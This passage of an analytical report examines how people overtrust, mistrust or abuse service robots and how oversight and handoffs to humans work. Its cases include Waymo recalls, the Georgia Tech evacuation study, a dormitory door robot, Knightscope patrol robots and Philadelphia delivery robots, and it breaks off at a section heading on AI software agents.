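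The company had already tried to fix this in June, when it recalled nearly 3,900 cars after at least 13 entries into freeway work zones (ABC7 San Francisco, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis*, 2026). Another 11 incidents in closed lanes followed between 1 October and 9 November (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). In response, one of the two November recalls barred the cars from freeways until Waymo has a better solution. The other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand, which Waymo had already corrected with new software. Both recalls covered the whole fleet of 4,488 cars.

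A highway patrol officer can set a temporary speed limit that isn't on any sign or map by weaving across the lanes with lights flashing. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that the first of these moving roadblocks he encountered confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind it. Drivers can tell that the officer is in charge without knowing the procedure. The Waymo car apparently treated the patrol cars as slow traffic with a gap beside it.

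Remote assistants could explain such a scene to the car, but only if the car asks, and on a freeway it must slow down before the answer arrives. At 65 miles an hour, a car covers about 290 metres in ten seconds, enough to reach the workers. It should treat cones across a lane or a patrol car blocking the road as an order to stay back, and ask for permission to pass, not for confirmation that the road is closed. Some of these requests will be needless, and a slow car on a fast road is a danger, but the highway patrol can't hold traffic back for a road crew if one car in the queue tries to drive around the closure.

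## People who trust a robot too much

People who believe a robot has a situation under control have no reason to fetch a person, so overtrust can prevent a handoff even when staff are nearby. People can misjudge how competent a robot is, whether it has permission to be where it is, or whether a person is listening through it. These mistakes need different remedies. For example, telling a resident that a delivery robot often gets lost won't help her decide whether to let it into the building.

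### A guide robot in a smoky corridor

In an experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, people followed a robot during what looked like a fire, although some of them had just watched it get lost (*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, 2016).

Georgia Tech's press release *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes the procedure. The 42 volunteers, mostly college students, did not know what the study was about. Each followed a brightly coloured robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, and for some volunteers it first went into the wrong room and circled there twice.

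The volunteers then closed the door, filled in a survey and read a magazine article. Meanwhile, the researchers released artificial smoke into the hallway the volunteers had come through, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red lights and pointing with white arms to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway they had entered through.

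All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had seen it perform badly a few minutes earlier. The researchers then made the faults more obvious for the remaining 16 volunteers. In one version, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down. In another, during the emergency, it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit and furniture in the way. Even then, most people did not leave the way they had come in, and some followed the robot's directions.

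Across all versions of the experiment, 27 of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail followed it or stood beside it, according to *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018). Since 13 of the 29 were in the main experiment, 14 of the 16 people in the follow-up versions must have done one or the other. Standing beside a robot is weaker evidence of trust than following it, but could be just as dangerous in a real fire.

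### Why they followed

Wagner and colleagues had expected people to abandon a robot that had got lost. In their account of trust, a person weighs up a risk, which in its simplest form is

risk of following = harm if the robot is wrong × probability that it is wrong.

A person follows the robot if the risk of doing so is lower than the risk they are willing to take. Watching the robot circle in the wrong room should raise the probability that it will fail, and therefore the risk of following it.

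One explanation for the result is that the volunteers thought they were unlikely to be harmed whatever the robot did. Several dismissed the danger as part of the experiment. Others said they had seen and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. If this explanation is right, the volunteers trusted the university not to hurt them, and the experiment shows little about their trust in the robot.

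The volunteers, most of whom had noticed the robot get lost on the way to a meeting, may also have thought that this mistake had no bearing on how it would perform in a fire. Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) report in *Piggybacking Robots* that several volunteers cited the robot's sign, which lit up during the evacuation, as a reason for following it. Somebody who reads "Emergency Guide Robot" may assume that the robot is good at handling emergencies.

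Participants may instead have followed the robot without weighing up anything. Many looked almost entirely at the robot and did not notice the exit sign. Wagner and colleagues accept that this might not count as trust, because their definition requires a person to know that there is a choice. When the researchers asked afterwards, 81% said that following the robot meant they trusted it, but they may have inferred this from what they had just done.

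The explanation matters when choosing a remedy. If people don't notice the exit sign, a brighter sign should help more than a warning about the robot.

### How much the experiment shows

The samples were small. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow a robot that had got lost, a group of 13 would contain no refusals about one time in 18. The experiment therefore shows that most people in that corridor followed the robot, but it can't rule out that the robot's earlier mistakes made some people less willing to follow it.

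A more serious problem is that every volunteer met a robot, so we can't tell how many would have gone to the back of the building anyway. The study had no comparison group that saw the smoke without a robot, or with a plain arrow in its place. The smoke was in the hallway the volunteers had come through, so avoiding it was sensible. The version with the dark room is better evidence of overtrust, because the robot was pointing somewhere that made little sense to go in a fire, but it involved only a few people.

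The same research group got the opposite result online. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), people trying to get out of a virtual maze chose whether to use a robot guide. Wagner and colleagues, summarising this line of work, report that when players were told they had 30 seconds to survive an emergency, a single failure by the robot cut the number who chose to follow it by 50%. When players were instead earning a bonus for speed, the number fell by only 30%, and some who no longer trusted the robot used it because they thought it was better than no guide. The group also built an online version of the meeting-room scenario in which the robot got lost before the emergency, and again many people stopped following it.

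The online players had to decide whether to use the robot, whereas in the corridor it just pointed. Having to decide may have made the players think about the robot's record. The robot's physical presence may also matter. Wagner and colleagues cite another team's experiment in which people threw books in the bin when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it told them by video from another room. Online studies may therefore underestimate how readily people obey a robot standing in front of them.

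A later physical experiment supports the finding that people follow robots. In *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning during what participants thought was an ordinary robot study. The robot offered to lead them to a more distant and less familiar exit, and 95.28% went with it. The study had 112 participants, but the percentage fits 101 out of 106, so the researchers probably left a few out of the count. They compared individuals with groups and two robot designs, so the result is stronger evidence that people follow a robot than that they follow one that has just failed. The participants also knew they were in a university experiment.

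Other people can make someone less likely to follow a robot. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) refers to earlier simulations by its research group in which people often followed the crowd and ignored the robot's suggestions. This is consistent with real evacuations, in which people usually form calm, orderly crowds and move together, according to *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020). A visitor alone in a corridor is probably the person most likely to follow a faulty robot.

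*Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), from the same line of research, lists influences on trust that the experiments did not settle, including people's general attitude to automation, the cause of the emergency and how human the robot looks. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) gives overtrust, along with legal liability, as a reason for robots to keep out of the way during an evacuation and leave the guiding to others. It also says that a guide can help people who have lost their bearings, so keeping robots out of the way has a drawback.

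### A robot at a dormitory door

Booth and colleagues avoided the problem of trust in the experimenters by testing people who did not know they were in an experiment. In March 2016 they put a small wheeled robot at the locked doors of two Harvard student dormitories between 7 p.m. and midnight. A hidden operator controlled the robot, which asked people who approached, "Would you let me in?" The robot could not open the door or get through before it closed, so it needed somebody to hold the door or press the button for wheelchair users.

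The students had good reason to refuse. Signs at every entrance warned them not to let strangers follow them in, and less than a week before, all of them had received an email about thieves who did this. The university had also received several bomb threats in recent years, and the robot carried a camera.

In some trials, the robot was inside and asked to be let out. In others, it carried a box of biscuits from a local shop and also said it was making a delivery. In these trials it displayed the logo of Robot Grub, a delivery company the researchers had invented.

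| | People on their own who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot asking to leave | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| Plain robot asking to enter | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| "Delivery" robot asking to enter | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

Among people who were alone, the disguise raised the share who helped from 19% to 76%. Several people who met the plain robot said they couldn't tell what it was for, while almost everyone who met the disguised one thought it was delivering biscuits. They seem to have treated a plausible purpose as permission to enter, although a thief could have copied everything the robot showed them.

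Groups let the plain robot in much more often than individuals did, 71% of the time compared with 19%. Part of the difference arises because presumably only one member of a group has to hold the door. If each person independently had a 19% chance of doing so, about 40% of groups of the sizes in the study would have let the robot in. The actual figure was much higher, so people probably also behaved differently in a group. Booth and colleagues suggest that the presence of others reassured them and that some kept their doubts to themselves.

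The researchers also concluded that people were as likely to let the robot out as in, because the difference between 40% (out) and 19% (in) was not statistically significant. But with only 10 people in one condition and 16 in the other, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Students may have been more careful about letting robots in than the conclusion suggests.

### Suspecting a bomb and opening the door

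In 15 of the 72 trials, somebody mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, but they still helped it in 13 of those trials. People who did not mention a bomb helped in 29 of 57 trials.

This result does not show that fear of a bomb makes people more helpful. The difference was not quite statistically significant, and the interview questions may explain some of it. The researchers asked people who had helped what had concerned them, but asked people who had refused why they refused. People are more likely to mention a bomb when asked about their concerns. Some may also have thought of the danger only when the interviewer asked, after the robot was inside. Others declined to be interviewed.

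Some people let the robot in despite having doubts. One group asked whether it had "swipe", meaning a card for the door. The robot repeated its request, and they let it in. Booth and colleagues suggest that the students assumed somebody else would deal with any danger, since each building had a security guard on duty. These bystanders failed to escalate their doubts, and a guard can't act on a suspicion that nobody reports. One student did shout for the guard and run to him, but the guard knew about the study and let both the student and the robot in.

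The experiment may not measure trust in robots. Booth and colleagues counted every successful entry as overtrust, but some people may have held the door out of politeness, and one student admitted that she had helped only to get a video for social media. People may also let in robots because they let in almost anybody. The researchers did not compare the robot with a human stranger, but they cite a US government report from around 1999 in which undercover agents got into restricted areas of airports behind employees in 71 of 75 attempts.

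There is also evidence that compliance has limits. Booth and colleagues describe an experiment by another team in which a robot in a home asked people for odd favours, such as pouring orange juice into a plant pot. People were less willing to do things they couldn't undo, and nobody did anything that breached digital privacy.

Real delivery robots will soon create the same situation, for instance when Baemin's robots need to get through the locked entrances of apartment buildings. If the robot calls the customer or the building's staff to open the door, other residents can follow a simple rule of never letting a robot in. If the company relies on passers-by instead, residents will get used to helping robots, and an impostor will get in more easily.

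### An emergency button in Huntington Park

NBC News' *A RoboCop, a park and a fight* (2019) describes a 2019 fight in the car park of Salt Lake Park in Huntington Park, a city near Los Angeles. The park had a patrol robot, made by Knightscope, that was about five feet tall and had the word "POLICE" on its body. When the fight started, Cogo Guebara ran to the robot and pressed its emergency button.

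The robot told her to step out of the way. She kept pushing the button, and it kept ringing. She thought the robot might need to see her face, so she crouched in front of its camera, but that did not help either. Rudy Espericuta, who was with her, then called 911. About 15 minutes later, after the fight ended, an ambulance crew took away a woman with a bleeding head wound. Meanwhile, the robot continued on its route, stopping now and then to ask visitors to keep the park clean.

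Cosme Lozano, the city's police chief, told NBC News that the button called Knightscope instead of the police because the department had not yet connected the robot to its dispatch centre. Live video from the robot's cameras also went only to the company. NBC News does not report whether anyone at Knightscope received Guebara's call, but the ringing suggests that nobody answered.

Visitors to the Japanese railway station made the opposite mistake, not realizing that a person could hear them. Guebara's mistake was more dangerous because it delayed a call for help. It was also reasonable to assume that a robot that had an emergency button and was labeled "POLICE" was connected to the police.

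The park had no sign explaining the robot. Lozano said the department did not want to advertise functions that weren't working yet. But this left visitors with no warning that the button didn't work, and the police could have covered it until it did. Another visitor reasonably asked the reporter, "Should I still call 911?" A sentence on the robot could have answered her question.

Knightscope had a reason to leave the public uncertain about what its robot could do. Its executive vice president, Stacey Stephens, told NBC News that people might imagine the robot had all sorts of abilities and decide to commit their crimes elsewhere. But law-abiding visitors can't know more about the robot than criminals do, so parents may overestimate it too. A worker at the park's snack bar said that people felt secure enough to leave their children there.

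Knightscope's *What Happened in Huntington Park?* (February 2020) stated that the button now reached police dispatchers immediately. The company did not say when this changed. It also published a police analysis comparing June to December 2019 with the same months in 2018, before the robot came. Crime and incident reports fell from 48 to 26, and citations from 120 to 38. The analysis describes the robot as "operating at full capacity" in that period, although the button did not reach the police for part of it. The published figures don't include how many people pressed the button or how long they waited.

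The city kept the robot. In August 2024, Knightscope announced that the police had renewed its contract for a sixth year.

### Who answers a patrol robot today

It can be hard for the public to find out where a robot's button leads. In 2023 New York City put a Knightscope robot in the Times Square subway station from midnight to 6 a.m. According to the Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams Makes Public Safety Related Announcement*, the robot's button connected people immediately to a "live person" for questions, concerns or reports of an incident. Gothamist's *There’s a new sheriff in Times Square … and it's an NYPD robot* (2023) reported that the button was the size of a coin and reached a dispatcher for 311, the city's number for non-urgent matters. Mendelsohn, in *What Was New York’s New Robocop?*, described it as a way to call a police officer.

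The first two descriptions agree, since a 311 dispatcher is a live person. But someone being followed through a station at three in the morning needs to know whether the button connects them to the police or a helpline. The city had planned for a police officer to accompany the robot throughout the trial, which would have made the button less important.

A robot's video often goes to different people than its button does. In New York, as in Goyang, the robot's cameras sent pictures to the police, but the New York button reached 311. In DeKalb County, Georgia, officers can access the robots through the police department's Real Time Crime Center once somebody has notified the police, according to 95.5 WSB's *Robots join DeKalb County police in crime-fighting efforts* (2026). This access helps officers who already know about an incident, but a person who waves at a camera for help may be recorded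 without anyone watching.

Having human guards near the robots would reduce this problem, and parts of the industry are moving that way. 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, published with Proof News, found evidence of at least 21 deployments of security robots since 2015, of which at least 13 had ended. San Antonio's airport gave up its robot after a month's trial in 2024, partly because the robot did not respond efficiently when a door alarm sounded. In 2026, Knightscope bought a company that supplies security guards. *Knightscope Details K7 Rollout Plans, Security Integration Challenges* (Bosch, 2026) reports that Knightscope's executives explained the strategy of combining robots with traditional guarding to financial analysts in November. A guard on the site can take over in person if somebody is watching for the robot's alerts and the guard is nearby.

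Language models may make it harder for callers to tell whether a person is listening. In October 2026 the company Talkaphone introduced conversational AI that lets emergency call stations, such as those in transport hubs, also give directions in several languages (SecurityInfoWatch, *Talkaphone Introduces EZinfo Conversational AI for Emergency Communication Stations*, 2026). Guebara could at least tell from the ringing tone that nobody had picked up. If software answers at once in a fluent voice, a frightened caller may think that help is on its way. A station that offers both services should therefore say at the start whether the caller is speaking to a person or a program.

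### Warnings, doubts and visible faults

Letting people see a robot's faults reduces overtrust in some conditions but not others. A single failure deterred many of the online players but nobody in the main fire experiment. Georgia Tech reports that people in the corridor questioned the robot's directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. A fault they had seen ten minutes earlier or heard about from staff had little influence. A museum therefore can't rely on visitors to question its guide robot's directions just because they saw it get lost at the entrance.

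Telling people about a robot's limits has also worked poorly. In one follow-up version of the fire experiment, an experimenter told people that the robot had broken down, and volunteers still followed it. Most of the Connect 4 players who heard that a person controlled their robot did not believe it. These groups were small, but the results suggest that a single spoken statement has little effect if the robot's behavior then contradicts it. A broken guide robot that lights up and points looks like a working one, so it would be safer for staff to switch it off.

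A robot can worsen overtrust by explaining itself. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, simulated a building evacuation in which the robot pointed one way and a crowd of animated characters went another. People were more likely to follow the robot if it gave a reason. A language model can give a convincing reason for either direction, so explanations that help people when the robot is right can also lead them into danger when it is wrong.

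Expressing uncertainty seems more promising, because it can vary with the situation. A guide robot could say that it isn't sure and draw attention to the exit signs instead of pointing. This would also give people a choice, as the online experiments did. The fire experiments can't show whether people would listen, because the robot in the corridor pointed without expressing doubt. Expressing uncertainty also wouldn't help with a mistake that the robot doesn't detect, such as the misread traffic light in Tallinn.

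Any such remedy should make people follow less often when the robot is wrong without putting them off when it is right. Suppose a robot points to a safe exit nine times in ten, and people who ignore it find one seven times in ten:

| | Share who follow when the robot is right | Share who follow when it is wrong | Share who reach a safe exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 95% | 95% | 89% |
| The same warning every time | 60% | 60% | 82% |
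| A warning only when the robot is wrong | 95% | 60% | 91% |

The general warning reduces trust but leaves more people in danger. An experiment that tests a remedy only on a faulty robot would not detect this harm, and the warning would look like a success. In this example, brighter exit signs might help more than the targeted warning, which helps only slightly because the robot is seldom wrong and most people still follow it when it is.

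### Labels and call buttons

The fire robot was labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", the dormitory robot had a delivery logo, and the patrol robot had "POLICE" on its body. *Overtrusting robots*, a research agenda on the problem, points out that some robots' human-likeness encourages people to trust them in a way they wouldn't trust a factory arm. But the dormitory robot was a plain machine on wheels, and a logo and a box of biscuits were enough to persuade most people who met it alone. Owners can change the words on a robot in an afternoon, so they should check that the words are true, and a city should not write "POLICE" on a robot whose button doesn't reach the police.

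A truthful label doesn't prove that a robot is authorised, since anyone can print the same label. Residents need a way to check with another source, such as a list at the front desk or a message from the neighbour who ordered the food.

The label on an emergency button should state who answers, at what hours, and what to do if nobody does. The robot should also say aloud what is happening to the call, because people under stress may not read the label. If nobody has answered after ten seconds, it could say, "No one is answering. Please call 911."

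Announcing that nobody is answering could matter more than how often somebody answers. Suppose a working button reaches a dispatcher 15 seconds sooner than a telephone would, but a person whose call goes unanswered keeps pressing for a minute before phoning. The button then saves time on average only if somebody answers more than 80% of calls. If the robot announces after ten seconds that nobody is answering, and the person phones at once, that threshold falls to 40%.

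The owner can test most of this without an emergency. Staff could press the button at random times, including at night, and record who answers and how quickly. They could also ask visitors who they think will answer. If many say the police, but the calls go to a company's helpline, the label is misleading even if its wording is accurate.

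## People who attack a robot or ignore its instructions

Children in an Osaka shopping complex repeatedly blocked a robot's path, and some went on to kick, punch and shake it. One child called it an idiot eight times, and a couple of times a child hit its head with a bottle. The robot, a Robovie like the one at the railway station, politely asked anyone in its way to step aside and moved off in the opposite direction if they didn't. IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* describes the study, which Dražen Brščić and colleagues presented in 2015.

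This happened mainly when the children were in groups and no adults were near. An operator was controlling the robot from a distance, but that did not stop the children.

### Moving towards adults

The researchers used these observations to build a statistical model that estimated the probability of abuse from the length of the encounter, the number of pedestrians around, and whether the people nearby were taller or shorter than 1.4 metres, a rough substitute for age. When the risk became too high, the robot headed for a busier area or a taller person. The researchers first worked with a computer simulation of pedestrians, then tried the method in the mall, where it reduced the abuse.

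The robot was in effect handing the problem to the nearest adult without asking. The adult did not have to do anything, because children behave better when an adult is watching. But a shopper may not want to supervise a robot and the children following it.

Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda point out in a later paper, *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* (2024), that the robot also has to stop working while it escapes. This is a small problem for a patrol robot, which can patrol somewhere else. But a robot that gives directions at the foot of a staircase can't do that job anywhere else, and one carrying a hot meal will deliver it late.

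Height is also a poor guide to who is dangerous. Many wheelchair users are below 1.4 metres when seated, so the robot might leave them in the middle of a question. It might also leave a lost child. Designers could reduce this problem by having the robot leave only after somebody has blocked or hit it, but it would then be kicked a few more times before it escaped.

### Why the children did it

The same research group interviewed 23 children aged five to nine whom they had seen seriously abusing the robot. Most said they were curious about how it would react or enjoyed what they were doing. About three-quarters described the robot as human-like, and three children (13%) described it as machine-like. Half thought their behaviour was stressful or painful for it.

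The researchers interviewed only children who had abused the robot, so the interviews can't show whether making a robot more human-like discourages abuse or invites it. Children who walked past might have called the robot human-like just as often. A six-year-old may also say "I was curious" because it seems the safest answer after an adult has just seen them kicking a robot.

If children mistreat robots mainly out of curiosity, though, a robot that reacts strongly rewards them. Hiding should work better, and some evidence supports this. Another team's robot, Shelly, pulls its head and limbs into a shell for a while when children mistreat it. This reduced the abuse, and with a suitable hiding time the children stayed interested in playing with it. But hiding, like running away, stops the robot from doing its job.

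### Protesting aloud

Adults don't always stop when a robot asks them to. *Too good to be true* (2024) describes an experiment in which a small humanoid robot called Nao and a human each offered things to people. Several young adults of university age stole from the robot or handled it aggressively, but nobody did this to the human. The robot asked them to stop, with mixed results. The researchers suggest that the request may even have encouraged people who found it funny.

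Nishiwaki and colleagues report that attempts to arouse pity, and strong, emotional or polite words, have not worked well against abuse either. They therefore tried anger. Members of their laboratory watched videos of the abuse in the mall and described how they would react in the robot's place. From the answers, the researchers designed three kinds of anger:

- Furious: the robot turns from side to side, swings its arm and speaks fast, loudly and in a higher voice.
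- Quiet: it looks down, moves its arm as if clenching a fist and speaks in a lower voice.
- Scolding: it points at the person and lectures them in language slightly too difficult for a child.

The software keeps an anger score between 0 and 100. The score rises by 2 points for each second that somebody blocks the robot and falls by half a point for each second that the way is clear. Mild anger starts at 65 and strong anger at 95. A child who blocks the robot without a break would hear mild anger after about 33 seconds and strong anger after 48. Because the score falls slowly, repeated blocking also raises it over time. If a child blocks the robot for 20 seconds, lets it go for 10 and blocks it again, mild anger starts 15 seconds into the second attempt.

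In a laboratory test with children, only the furious version reduced how often they blocked the robot. The test focused on the early stage, when a single child gets in the way, because earlier research suggests that abuse builds up gradually and is very hard to stop once several children have joined in. It is less clear how a group in a mall would react. Children who had seen the robot rage and wave its arm might block it again the next day just to see it do the same thing.

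The robot would also eventually shout at people who have done nothing wrong, such as someone with a walking frame who couldn't move aside, because the score measures only how long somebody has been in the way. The robot could instead request an operator when the score reaches 65, so that a person could look at the scene before it shouted.

### Robots that reprimand people

Shop clerks and guards also have to correct customers, and researchers in Kyoto have tried giving robots some of that work. *Design of Moral Interactions for Service Robots in Public Environments* (Edirisinghe, 2024) describes a robot that worked in a shop for 13 days. It guided customers to products and reprimanded them, using software that checked whether they were wearing face masks. After interviewing shop staff, the researchers settled on three rules: the robot should make a friendly impression, never reprimand anybody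 by mistake, and phrase its reprimands as polite requests.

The second rule is by far the hardest to meet. Suppose 1,000 customers come in each day, 20 of them without masks, and the software judges 98% of people correctly. It will catch nearly all of the 20, but it will also flag about 20 of the 980 who are wearing masks, so about half of the reprimands will be wrong. Having a person check each picture before the robot speaks would mean about 40 checks a day, or a few minutes' work.

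The robot could also speak only when it is nearly certain that someone is not wearing a mask. If a wrong reprimand does nine times as much harm as a missed one, the rule for operator requests applies here too, and the robot should stay silent unless it is more than 90% sure. It would then miss some people without masks, but for a shop that is probably better than insulting a customer.

Many customers and staff liked the robot, although a few customers said they would rather have a human do the reprimanding. The researchers acknowledge in a later paper that they did not ask the people it had reprimanded, so the favourable opinions came from staff and from customers who had received only its friendly service.

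That later paper, *Field Trial of a Queue-Managing Security Guard Robot* (Edirisinghe, Satake and colleagues, 2024), partly fills the gap. This time the robot wore a guard's uniform and managed a queue at a children's amusement event for ten days. Three professional guards had told the researchers in interviews that trouble tends to start at the end of a queue, where a road interrupts it, and where it bends round a corner. The robot led newcomers to the end of the queue, made announcements, answered questions and reprimanded people who misbehaved.

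Visitors generally did what the robot asked, though some ignored it. Most of those interviewed liked it, including some it had reprimanded, and so did the event staff. However, a queue is a favourable test, because the robot asks less of people there than when it tells someone to put out a cigarette. People who have just arrived want to know where the end of the queue is, so they lose nothing by following the robot, and parents may be on their best behaviour in front of their children.

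Experiments suggest that people might well ignore a robot's instructions. According to Edirisinghe and colleagues, people feel less guilty about cheating in front of a robot than in front of a person. When they notice that a robot is monitoring them, they tend to judge it slow and unintelligent and expect to get away with what they are doing. In one trial, a robot that approached pedestrians like a guard got more of them to stop using their phones while walking than one with a friendly approach. Pedestrians don't need to like the robot, but a shop wants its customers to come back, so the guard-like approach may suit a shop less well.

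A subtler approach is to let people know that the robot has noticed them. In a third trial described by Edirisinghe, a robot in a hat shop recognised when a customer picked up or tried on a hat, and it made a friendly remark about the hat. The idea was that customers are less likely to misbehave when they know somebody is paying attention. Many visitors enjoyed the remarks, but the effect on misbehaviour remained unclear. The trial lasted 11 days, and a shop that loses two hats a month to thieves would expect fewer than one theft in that time even if the robot had no effect.

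Some reprimands failed at both the shop and the event, including one involving a child in the shop. When somebody ignores a human guard, a colleague can come over, and the robot needs a similar next step. It could make its request twice, then send the nearest member of staff a picture and a few words, such as "man pushing in near the front", so that they can decide whether it is worth arguing with the person. Without that step, everybody else in the queue learns that they can ignore the robot too.

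### Kicks and a protest in Philadelphia

Videos from Philadelphia in 2026 show people kicking delivery robots, sitting on them and covering them in graffiti. The robots belong to the company Avride and have carried Uber Eats orders there since 10 March, according to *Philly delivery robots expand to Grubhub and Wonder* (Cuffe, 2026). The videos reminded people of hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot that vandals wrecked in the same city in 2015.

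Videos can't show how common these attacks are. The state transport department estimated that there were eight robots before an expansion in June, and later reported roughly a dozen. Avride said in May that its robots averaged 10 trips a day. If that means 10 trips for each robot, they had made between 18,000 and 27,000 trips by late October. Even 100 attacks would be at most one in every 180 trips, though a dozen videos are enough to give a city a reputation for attacking robots. Companies could show how common the problem is by publishing the number of attacks and thefts per thousand trips, and how many of them ended a delivery. Despite the attacks, Avride announced in October that its robots would also deliver for Grubhub and the food halls of Grubhub's parent company, Wonder.

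Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor of communication, had been standing in front of Uber Eats robots for months to protest against the loss of work for human couriers. On 14 October 2026 she saw a robot on her way home and stepped into its path, but did not damage it. PhillyVoice's *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months* (2026) reports that she had been there "quite a long time" when police asked her to let it pass. She refused repeatedly, and they arrested her for disorderly conduct.

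Wilkins (2026) reports in *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot* that Marvin says she has a constitutional right to demonstrate on a pavement and plans to dispute the charge in court. Wilkins adds that the case leaves open who must ensure that a private company's robots have room on a public pavement. The protest also inconvenienced the person waiting for the meal and the restaurant that had cooked it, though neither had chosen to be involved.

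An operator can't settle that argument, but could end the standoff by sending the robot back the way it came and around another block. The meal would arrive late, and nobody would need to call the police. But if robots always give way, one determined person can close a street to them. A company might accept this for an afternoon, but hardly for months. The arrest does not seem to have worked any better, since Marvin says she will do it again (Sottile, 2026, *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot*).

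### Objections a company should listen to

A robot's sensors may register the same thing whether somebody is attacking it or has a good reason to interfere:

| What the robot detects | It could be abuse | It could be legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody stays in its way | A teenager wants to see it give up | A wheelchair user has no room to pass |
| A sudden push, or its wheels leave the ground | Somebody is tipping it over | A pedestrian is moving it off a kerb ramp |
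| Somebody pulls at the lid | A thief wants the food | The customer's app has failed to unlock it |
| Something covers a camera | Somebody is sabotaging it | A resident doesn't want it filming through her window |

A pedestrian who moves a stopped robot off a ramp is fixing a problem the company caused. The robot should record the location so that it doesn't stop there again. If the software logs every push as vandalism, the company will blame the public for its own bad choice of route.

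Complaints can carry the same kind of information. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Bremers and colleagues, 2024) describes two rubbish bins on wheels that hidden researchers steered around public squares in New York. When the team temporarily moved to a triangular traffic island, people complained that the robots put them at risk, and they understood the place better than the researchers did. The island was open enough for the robots, but it had a subway entrance in the middle and several pharmacies nearby, so people were hurrying across it along paths that the robots now blocked.

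Bu and colleagues warn that people who dislike a robot may keep away from it, so interviews with those who approached it will make it look more popular than it is. In the *Too good to be true* experiment, 388 people ignored the robot and 17 ignored the human. Most of the 388 were probably busy or unsure what they were meant to do, but a count of complaints would have missed any who disliked the robot.

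### Staff who do not want the robot

A robot that hands over to staff also depends on people who may not have wanted it there. Ashkenazi and colleagues' robot lost its January place in a UK university when the management changed. The researchers also proposed putting the robot in the room where volunteers advise visitors at a Scottish charity for refugees and asylum seekers. The charity's staff refused at once, although one of the researchers had volunteered there for two years. The staff had never seen the robot working and couldn't picture how the service would run with it in the room.

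The researchers asked for a meeting and showed the staff the robot answering questions about a local tax exemption. The staff became more positive but still wanted the robot in the lounge, where people went to relax and could choose whether to talk to it. They also looked for something useful it could do. One manager suggested that it enrol refugees in English courses, but the staff were reluctant to give it access to their database and the colleges did not cooperate. Eventually, they agreed that the robot would explain in the visitors' own languages how to hire a bicycle with a phone app.

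Each of these objections improved the plan. The lounge gave visitors a choice, and the robot didn't need anyone's asylum records to explain bicycle hire. The university managers agreed after the researchers showed them videos and every conversation the robot could have, and explained that they needed only a table. Ashkenazi and colleagues report no hostility from visitors at either place.

Two sites are too few to show how often a demonstration persuades people, and the report comes from researchers who eventually got permission, so it leaves out those who gave up. Still, asking staff before bringing in a robot takes little effort. Staff who never agreed to a robot can easily ignore its requests for help, or switch it off when they are busy, as some restaurants in Seoul did with their delivery robots.

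### Calling staff, sounding an alarm and filming

An operator who answers only when a robot calls spends little time on abuse. If Philadelphia's dozen robots make 120 trips a day, and one trip in 50 leads to trouble that takes three minutes to resolve, the operator spends about seven minutes a day resolving trouble.

The operator can also find out which column of the table applies by looking through the camera or asking, "Is the robot in your way?" A live voice would probably deter some attackers as well, because it shows them that a person is on the other end. But it can't stop someone determined to tip the robot into the road. That takes somebody nearby, such as the security staff on duty in the New York squares. The call also reduces privacy, because a stranger can see and hear whoever is around the robot, so the operator should tell people this at the start.

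A loud alarm is meant to get the same help from passers-by. The evidence that this works is indirect. Two laboratory studies cited by Nishiwaki and colleagues found that bystanders were more inclined to defend a robot when it, or other robots near it, reacted emotionally to abuse. Both studies used small robots and had only two people present. On a busy street, everybody may leave it to somebody else to step in. Anyone who does is confronting a person who has just kicked the robot, and protecting a delivery robot isn't worth the risk of injury. An alarm that goes off at every push would also embarrass a pedestrian who pushes the robot to clear a ramp, and would disturb the whole street.

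Video can help the police identify an attacker afterwards, but this is unlikely to deter people if they expect to get away with misbehaving in front of a robot. Video also doesn't show why somebody acted as they did. In September 2026, viral videos mocked a woman as a "robophobe" for blocking a delivery robot in Philadelphia, and commenters accused her of holding up life-saving medicine. Dooling (2026) pointed out in *No, Uber robots are not delivering medicine* that Uber Eats robots don't carry medicine.

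A robot has to film all the time to catch a kick that lasts a second, and nearly everybody it films is just walking past. Bu and colleagues asked people who had interacted with their robots for permission to use the recordings, but did not ask those who only passed by. A delivery company could keep far less footage if its robot continually overwrote its video and saved a minute only when it detected an impact or somebody lifted it. With two events in a ten-hour day, the robot would keep two minutes out of 600. An operator could look at each clip the same day, pass it to the police if a person was hurt or someone damaged the robot, and delete it if a pedestrian was only moving the robot out of the way.

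## Human oversight of AI software agents

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, such as looking up an order and issuing a refund, or editing a program and running it. Like a service robot, an agent can get stuck, ask a person for help or make a mistake it doesn't detect. Enough evidence now exists on agents that answer customers, write software and run small shops to compare them with service robots.

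### Transferring a customer to a person

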